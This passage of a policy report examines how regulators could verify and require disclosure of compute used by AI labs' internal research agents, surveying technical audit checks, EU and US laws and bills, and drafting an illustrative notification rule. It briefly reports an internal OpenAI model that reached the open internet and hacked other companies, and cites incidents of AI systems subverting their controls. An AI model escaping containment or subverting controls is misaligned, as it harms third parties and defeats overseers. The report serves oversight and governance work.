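Such proofs would help confirm the "model" column of a compute log. An auditor could then use the model's size and the number of tokens to estimate roughly how much arithmetic was involved, and compare that with the GPU-hours claimed. The proofs do not show who sent the request or why.

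### Which checks can tell internal from external inference?

The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes verification as confirming claims about AI systems, such as the size of training and inference resources, without exposing proprietary information. Most of the technical checks fit that description, but very few can tell who is using the inference:

| Check | What it can confirm | Can it tell internal from external? |
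|---|---|---|
| Chip inventories and cloud bills | Total chip time available | No |
| Power use | Roughly how busy the chips are | No |
| Current probes | Whether a workload looks like training or inference | No |
| Proofs of inference | Which model produced an output | No |
| Tags on jobs and agent logs | What the work was for | Yes, if the records are complete |
| Account and payment records | Who requested the work | Yes, for paying customers |
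| Network taps | What entered or left the data centre | Partly |

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a network tap on every link between a data centre and the outside world. The proposal focuses on traffic that serves external customers. The taps would record a hash of this traffic, a short code that changes if the data changes but does not reveal the data. A secure cluster could later compare the hashes with the original data without showing that data to the auditor.

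Customers' requests come from outside the lab, so an auditor could estimate how much compute the recorded traffic needed and compare that with the external inference in the log. If the traffic accounted for only 34 of the 40 units the invented lab logged as external, the other 6 might be internal, and internal inference could be 24 units instead of 18.

The network tap alone can't distinguish the lab's own requests from customers' requests, because requests from staff in an office also come from outside the data centre. An auditor would need account records to separate the two, and payment records to confirm that the customers are real. Free users make no payments, so the auditor could only sample their accounts and look for any that belong to the lab's staff or agents.

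## What do disclosure rules require now, and what would a new rule have to say?

No law in force requires a lab to report how much inference its research agents use or how many experiments it runs. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, found that US federal and state laws require companies to publish very little about how they automate research. European law requires more compute data, but only about training. Several rules cover the risks of models that labs use internally, and the reports those rules require could one day include compute figures.

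### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to document the compute used to train it, for example in FLOP, and the training time. The developer must give this information to the European Commission's AI Office on request, but does not have to publish it. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, which brings further duties for its developer.

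A voluntary code of practice describes how developers can comply. Its documentation form asks for training compute and for the compute a model needs to produce a standard amount of output. The second figure gives the compute per task but not how many tasks a lab's agents do. The code also allows but doesn't require developers to use inference compute as one of the triggers for extra tests of a model.

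Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models. It can demand any information it needs to check compliance, and it can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for misleading answers. The Commission could demand to know how much inference a developer runs internally if it could show that it needed the figure to assess a systemic risk.

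The main obstacle is the Act's exemption for research, testing and development done before a model is on the market or in service. Lawyers dispute how far this exemption reaches. On a broad reading, it covers everything a lab does with an unreleased model, including running thousands of research agents. On a narrow reading, a model that does a company's daily work is already in service, even if only the company's staff use it. Compute figures are most useful as a warning in the months before a release, and the broad reading exempts that period.

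### California and New York

California's frontier AI transparency act, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework that covers catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of those risks, normally every three months.

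This regular, confidential report on internal use is the closest thing to the warning that any law in force requires. But it covers only the risk of catastrophic harm, which the act defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A lab could triple its use of research agents and still truthfully report that this risk had not changed.

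New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar to California's law but gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of California's usual 15 days. IFP points out that neither law requires disclosure specific to automated research. In its view, neither would have forced OpenAI to disclose that an internal model had reached the open internet and hacked other companies. Illinois has also passed a frontier safety bill, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

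SB 53 also protects employees who report activities they reasonably believe create a catastrophic danger. A researcher who knew only that agent use had tripled would have trouble meeting that standard.

### What Congress is considering

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the US government about models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and about very large computing clusters. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. The order would have revealed large training runs and the computing capacity behind them, but not how many agents were running on that capacity.

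The current federal arrangement is the White House accord, which *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026), quoting Semafor, calls nonbinding. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. The companies have also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. Auditors hired to monitor model safety might look at how a lab divides its compute, but the companies could easily define the job too narrowly to include that.

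Three bills in Congress would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. The version introduced in July based its requirements on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would have required periodic confidential reports to the Commerce Department summarising the catastrophic risks of internal use, and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours. Like those in California's law, its reporting requirements covered risk but not compute. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and it still sets no binding federal safety standards.

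Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require labs to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The regulator could ask for a breakdown of compute use as part of an application, though Hashim and colleagues describe no such requirement. Even if the regulator asked, it would receive the figures when the model was ready for release, and the lab might already have been using the model for research for months.

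The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, could reveal the most. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reporting, more transparency and civil penalties, but does not mention compute data. The draft would place government evaluators inside the labs to test models before internal as well as external use. It would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, make companies accept "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development. Compute is an obvious input, and CAISI would have to measure it to enforce a limit, but officials would see the figures only after deciding that a limit was necessary.

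Timing is a serious problem for this bill, because most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. If it were enacted in January 2027, they would start in July 2028, four months after OpenAI's target date for having an automated researcher.

A narrower bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, comes closest to addressing automated AI research directly. IFP quotes a provision that would require a report on any internal model that, "when unprompted", had shown it could materially accelerate or automate AI research. Read literally, "when unprompted" might exclude most current automated research, because research agents usually start from a person's instruction.

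| Rule | Status | Compute data it asks for | Would it reveal internal inference or experiments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Training compute of each model | Only if the Commission asks and the research exemption does not apply |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Only a training-compute threshold | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Only a training-compute threshold | No |
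| 2023 executive order | Rescinded | Large training runs and clusters | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | None in the July version's reports on internal use | No |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | None announced | Probably not |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Possibly, through limits on inputs | Possibly |

The British government has chosen not to legislate on this for now. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that risks now emerge earlier, during development, but that the institute is not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

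### Why training-compute thresholds miss research agents

Where these rules use compute at all, they mostly count the operations used to train one model. That made sense when the EU drafted its AI Act. Epoch AI, writing with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, explains that pre-training was then 90% to 99% of training compute, and that more of it reliably produced a stronger model. Training compute is also a practical basis for rules because developers know roughly how much they will use before they start, and auditors can check it afterwards.

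The link between training compute and capability has since weakened. OpenAI's o1-high scored 77% on a set of difficult science questions, against 48% for GPT-4o, and Epoch AI thinks the extra training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Labs also train small models to imitate large ones, and the compute total for the small model usually leaves out what was used to train the large one. Totals can also omit the compute used to generate artificial training data, which the EU Act counts but the 2023 executive order did not.

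In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) adds that a lab can get better results from a finished model by giving it more compute for each task. He cites research suggesting that using 10 times the inference compute can improve performance by the same amount as using 3 to 10 times the pre-training compute. On those figures, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the EU threshold, could perform like one trained with 1.5 to 5 times the threshold. Ord also warns that if labs use large amounts of inference to produce training data, policymakers may know less about what the best models can do.

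A better formula for training compute would fix some of this but would still leave out the compute used by research agents. In its second quarter, the invented lab used 18 units of internal inference, or 90 million H100-hours. At 15% utilisation, that comes to 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost five times the EU threshold. None of it would count towards any model's training compute unless the output became training data.

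Individually, the lab's experiments would fall below the threshold because the compute is split among so many of them. Together they used about 10^26 FLOP, ten times the threshold. Divided equally among 1,000 experiments, that is about 10^23 FLOP each, a hundredth of the threshold.

Epoch AI suggests that policymakers could regulate organisations instead of individual models, which would avoid arguments about what counts as training. This approach is better for an early warning, because the warning depends on the total amount of research done on a company's chips.

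### Do the labs' own rules use compute?

The companies have set their own thresholds for automated research. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has two. A model reaches "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can improve itself without people. Two possible signs of this are an agent that outperforms human research scientists and an improvement the size of a full model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

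Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also had two levels in its 2025 versions. The first applied when using a model had substantially accelerated AI progress, and the February 2025 version gave twice the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The second applied when a model could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at a comparable total cost.

Neither framework uses compute allocation as a trigger. Google DeepMind's second level comes closest, because the cost of replacing a team with agents is mostly the cost of the agents' inference and experiments. The company would need records of both to judge whether it had reached that level.

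Google DeepMind's example threshold for acceleration is a doubling, as is Anthropic's threshold, while OpenAI's second sign requires a fivefold speed-up. A lab could go well past the pace that METR estimated for Anthropic without coming near OpenAI's threshold. All three thresholds depend on measuring progress that has already happened, so a compute trigger would complement them.

### A rule, clause by clause

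The clauses below are one way to write a disclosure rule. All numbers in them are illustrative.

The rule should apply to any company that, together with its affiliates, uses more than 50 million H100-hours of research compute in a quarter. About 23,000 H100s running day and night would use that much, which is less than 4% of the compute Epoch AI estimates for the smallest of the five developers it tracks. The total should include compute that contractors use on the company's behalf. Revenue is a poor test because a lab that sold nothing would be exempt, however fast its research was going.

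IFP would like companies to publish, among other things, a breakdown of their compute use and the ratio of compute used for AI-designed experiments to compute used for human-designed ones. The ratio would be very useful. The breakdown would be less so, because it puts all research activities other than training in a single category. If the invented lab combined its experiments, evaluation and internal inference in this way, it would report 1.8-fold growth, from 35 units to 63, even though its internal inference grew 3.6-fold. Research agents therefore need their own line, separate from staff's other uses, monitoring and the generation of training data. Each line should be in H100-hours, calculated with conversion ratios that the regulator publishes. Companies should also report the number of tokens for inference and the number of runs for experiments.

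A new rule should require monthly reports, due within 15 days. AISI warned in its November primer that faster progress could outpace efforts to measure capabilities and develop safeguards, so California's quarterly reports would be too slow to serve as a warning.

After a jump. A company should not wait for its monthly report if something unusual happens. A clause might read as follows.

As an illustration, a new rule could require a covered developer to notify the regulator within 72 hours after any 28-day period that meets either of two conditions. The first is that the developer's inference for research agents, or its experiment compute, exceeded 5 million H100-hours, and growth since the 28 days that ended 13 weeks earlier was at least 1.5 times the usual growth. The second is that its inference for research agents exceeded 10%, 20%, 40% or 80% of its research compute for the first time.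 Usual growth would be the geometric mean of growth over the four preceding 13-week periods. The developer would have to calculate use per day of operation and list any days on which it suspended work. The notice would also have to give the growth of total compute and of external inference, and the developer's explanation.

The invented lab would have to send a notice under both parts. If research agents account for all its internal inference, growth was 1.8 times the usual rate, and their share of research compute passed 10%.

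If a lab's use suddenly jumped to 1.8 times its trend and stayed there, the 28-day total would pass the limit in part (a) after about 18 days, and the regulator would know within three weeks. If the invented lab wrongly included a one-off $16 million mathematics project, its 28-day total would rise by only 29%, which would not set off the alarm on its own.

Averaging over four periods helps detect a gradual acceleration. Suppose quarterly growth rises from 2-fold to 2.6-fold and then to 3.4-fold. Each rate is only 1.3 times the one before, so neither increase would pass the limit if the rule compared growth only with the previous quarter. But 3.4-fold growth is 1.6 times the four-period average, which would require a notice.

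OpenAI's figures show why part (b) is necessary. The median researcher's output tokens grew 56-fold in the seven months to June 2026, or about 5.6-fold a quarter. In late August, the median researcher's spending was perhaps 5.5 times its level 13 weeks earlier. If total use grew at a similar rate, part (a) would have produced no notice during one of the fastest increases any lab has published, because growth that fast had become normal. The levels in part (b) would still have applied as agents took up a larger share of research compute.

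The clause also lets a regulator require a notice about compute without first defining recursive self-improvement or deciding how to tell it apart from routine AI development, a question Jackson raises in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*.

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop systems for confidential reporting. They name four metrics as promising candidates, which are the distribution of compute, the capital share, how labs use AI in high-stakes decisions, and incidents in which AI systems subvert the controls on them. Collecting all four together makes sense because a jump in agent use would be much more worrying if such incidents were also rising.

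In the United States, the natural recipient of these reports is CAISI. The figures would go unused without people who can interpret them. IFP wants CAISI to have at least $84 million a year, a direct line to senior officials and the power to place its own staff inside labs.

Chan and colleagues suggest publishing industry-wide totals, which would protect individual labs reasonably well but could hide a surge at one of them. The regulator could also publish how many companies sent a notice that month, without naming them, so the public would know if at least one lab had seen a jump. Rivals could still learn something from the totals, because each lab could subtract its own figures to get the combined use of the others. That would reveal little about any one lab if there were five, but if there were only two, each would learn the other's figures.

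An independent auditor should check the logs using the methods already described. The auditors that companies are hiring under the White House accord could start in January if their contracts allowed it. FRONTIER and MONITOR rely on independent verification organisations, while SAFE would use government staff.

A new rule would have to set a penalty. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which the invented lab spends on research compute in two hours, so a fine of this size would have little effect on it. A fine set as a percentage of turnover, as in the EU, is a much stronger deterrent. The penalty should apply only to late or false reports, since fining a surge would encourage labs to hide it.

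### What happens after a notice?

A notice is of little use if nobody knows how to respond to it. IFP says the government and the companies have not agreed on any guidelines for an explosion in capabilities caused by automated research. It wants CAISI to write them in advance, with thresholds for unacceptable risk and "if-then" commitments that link each threshold to a response. The guidelines would also say how much human oversight automated research needs. IFP thinks the main value would come from government and industry planning together, even if nobody followed the guidelines exactly.

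In IFP's version of pacing, crossing a threshold would prompt officials to consider moving researchers and compute away from the riskiest automated research. Those resources could instead go towards serving customers and developing new applications, or towards safety research and society's defences. IFP stresses that AI could still progress much faster than it does today.

Compute use alone would be weak grounds for such a step. With the invented rates used earlier for raw surges, five labs would send about seven notices a year under part (a), and only one or two would coincide with an acceleration. The response should therefore begin with questions and become stronger only as other evidence comes in:

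| What the regulator knows | Possible response |
|---|---|
| A notice, with total compute and customer use growing just as fast | Check the lab's explanation against next month's report |
| A notice that company growth does not explain | Ask for compute efficiency and the test scores of unreleased models, and send evaluators to the lab |
| Efficiency or scores also above trend | Brief senior officials and begin the reallocation that the lab and the government have planned |

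The first two steps impose very little burden if the alarm is false. The third could impose a large one, but by then the regulator would have evidence of faster progress as well as heavier compute use. The monthly reports would also show whether the lab had really moved its compute.

### Objections to a rule

Companies would first object that their compute breakdown is a trade secret. IFP considers such concerns manageable because, it argues, most frontier companies in the United States and China already understand the industry-level metrics, and the public interest in how individual companies automate research outweighs commercial sensitivity. Confidential reporting would address much of this objection, but it would also put every lab's figures in a single office, making that office a target for foreign intelligence services. The regulator could reduce the damage from a leak by collecting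 only totals for each category and leaving project names and details with the auditors.

The rule could also reveal to rivals how fast a lab is moving. Even an anonymous count of notices could make competitors speed up, because they would know that another lab had pulled ahead. Publishing anything carries this risk, but the count would add only a little to what labs already learn about each other from chip contracts, released models and the statistics that OpenAI chooses to share. If officials thought the count was dangerous in a particular month, they could withhold it and still act on the notices.

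Cost is a weaker objection, because labs already track most of this data. A reporting team of ten people at $500,000 each would cost $5 million a year, or about 0.1% of the hypothetical lab's spending on research compute.

A lab could try to game the rule by holding its growth at 1.4 times the usual rate, or by starting to count some of its agents' work as product development. The monthly reports would still show the growth, and auditors could look for sudden changes in labelling. A determined lab could probably hide a modest surge for a few months, but hiding a tenfold surge would be much harder and would require misleading its auditors.

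IFP opposes making this kind of disclosure compulsory and wants companies to publish the data voluntarily. It would reserve legal mandates for risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the documents that describe how models should behave. One of its general criteria is to avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and other organisations said that voluntary measures reach "only as far as tech companies will allow" and called for compulsory, independent audits.

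The record of voluntary disclosure so far supports requiring companies to report, at least confidentially. Anthropic has disclosed compute shares for one week, OpenAI has disclosed a growth rate but no absolute figure, and Google and Meta have disclosed almost nothing. A company whose research was suddenly speeding up would have more reason than usual to withhold this information.
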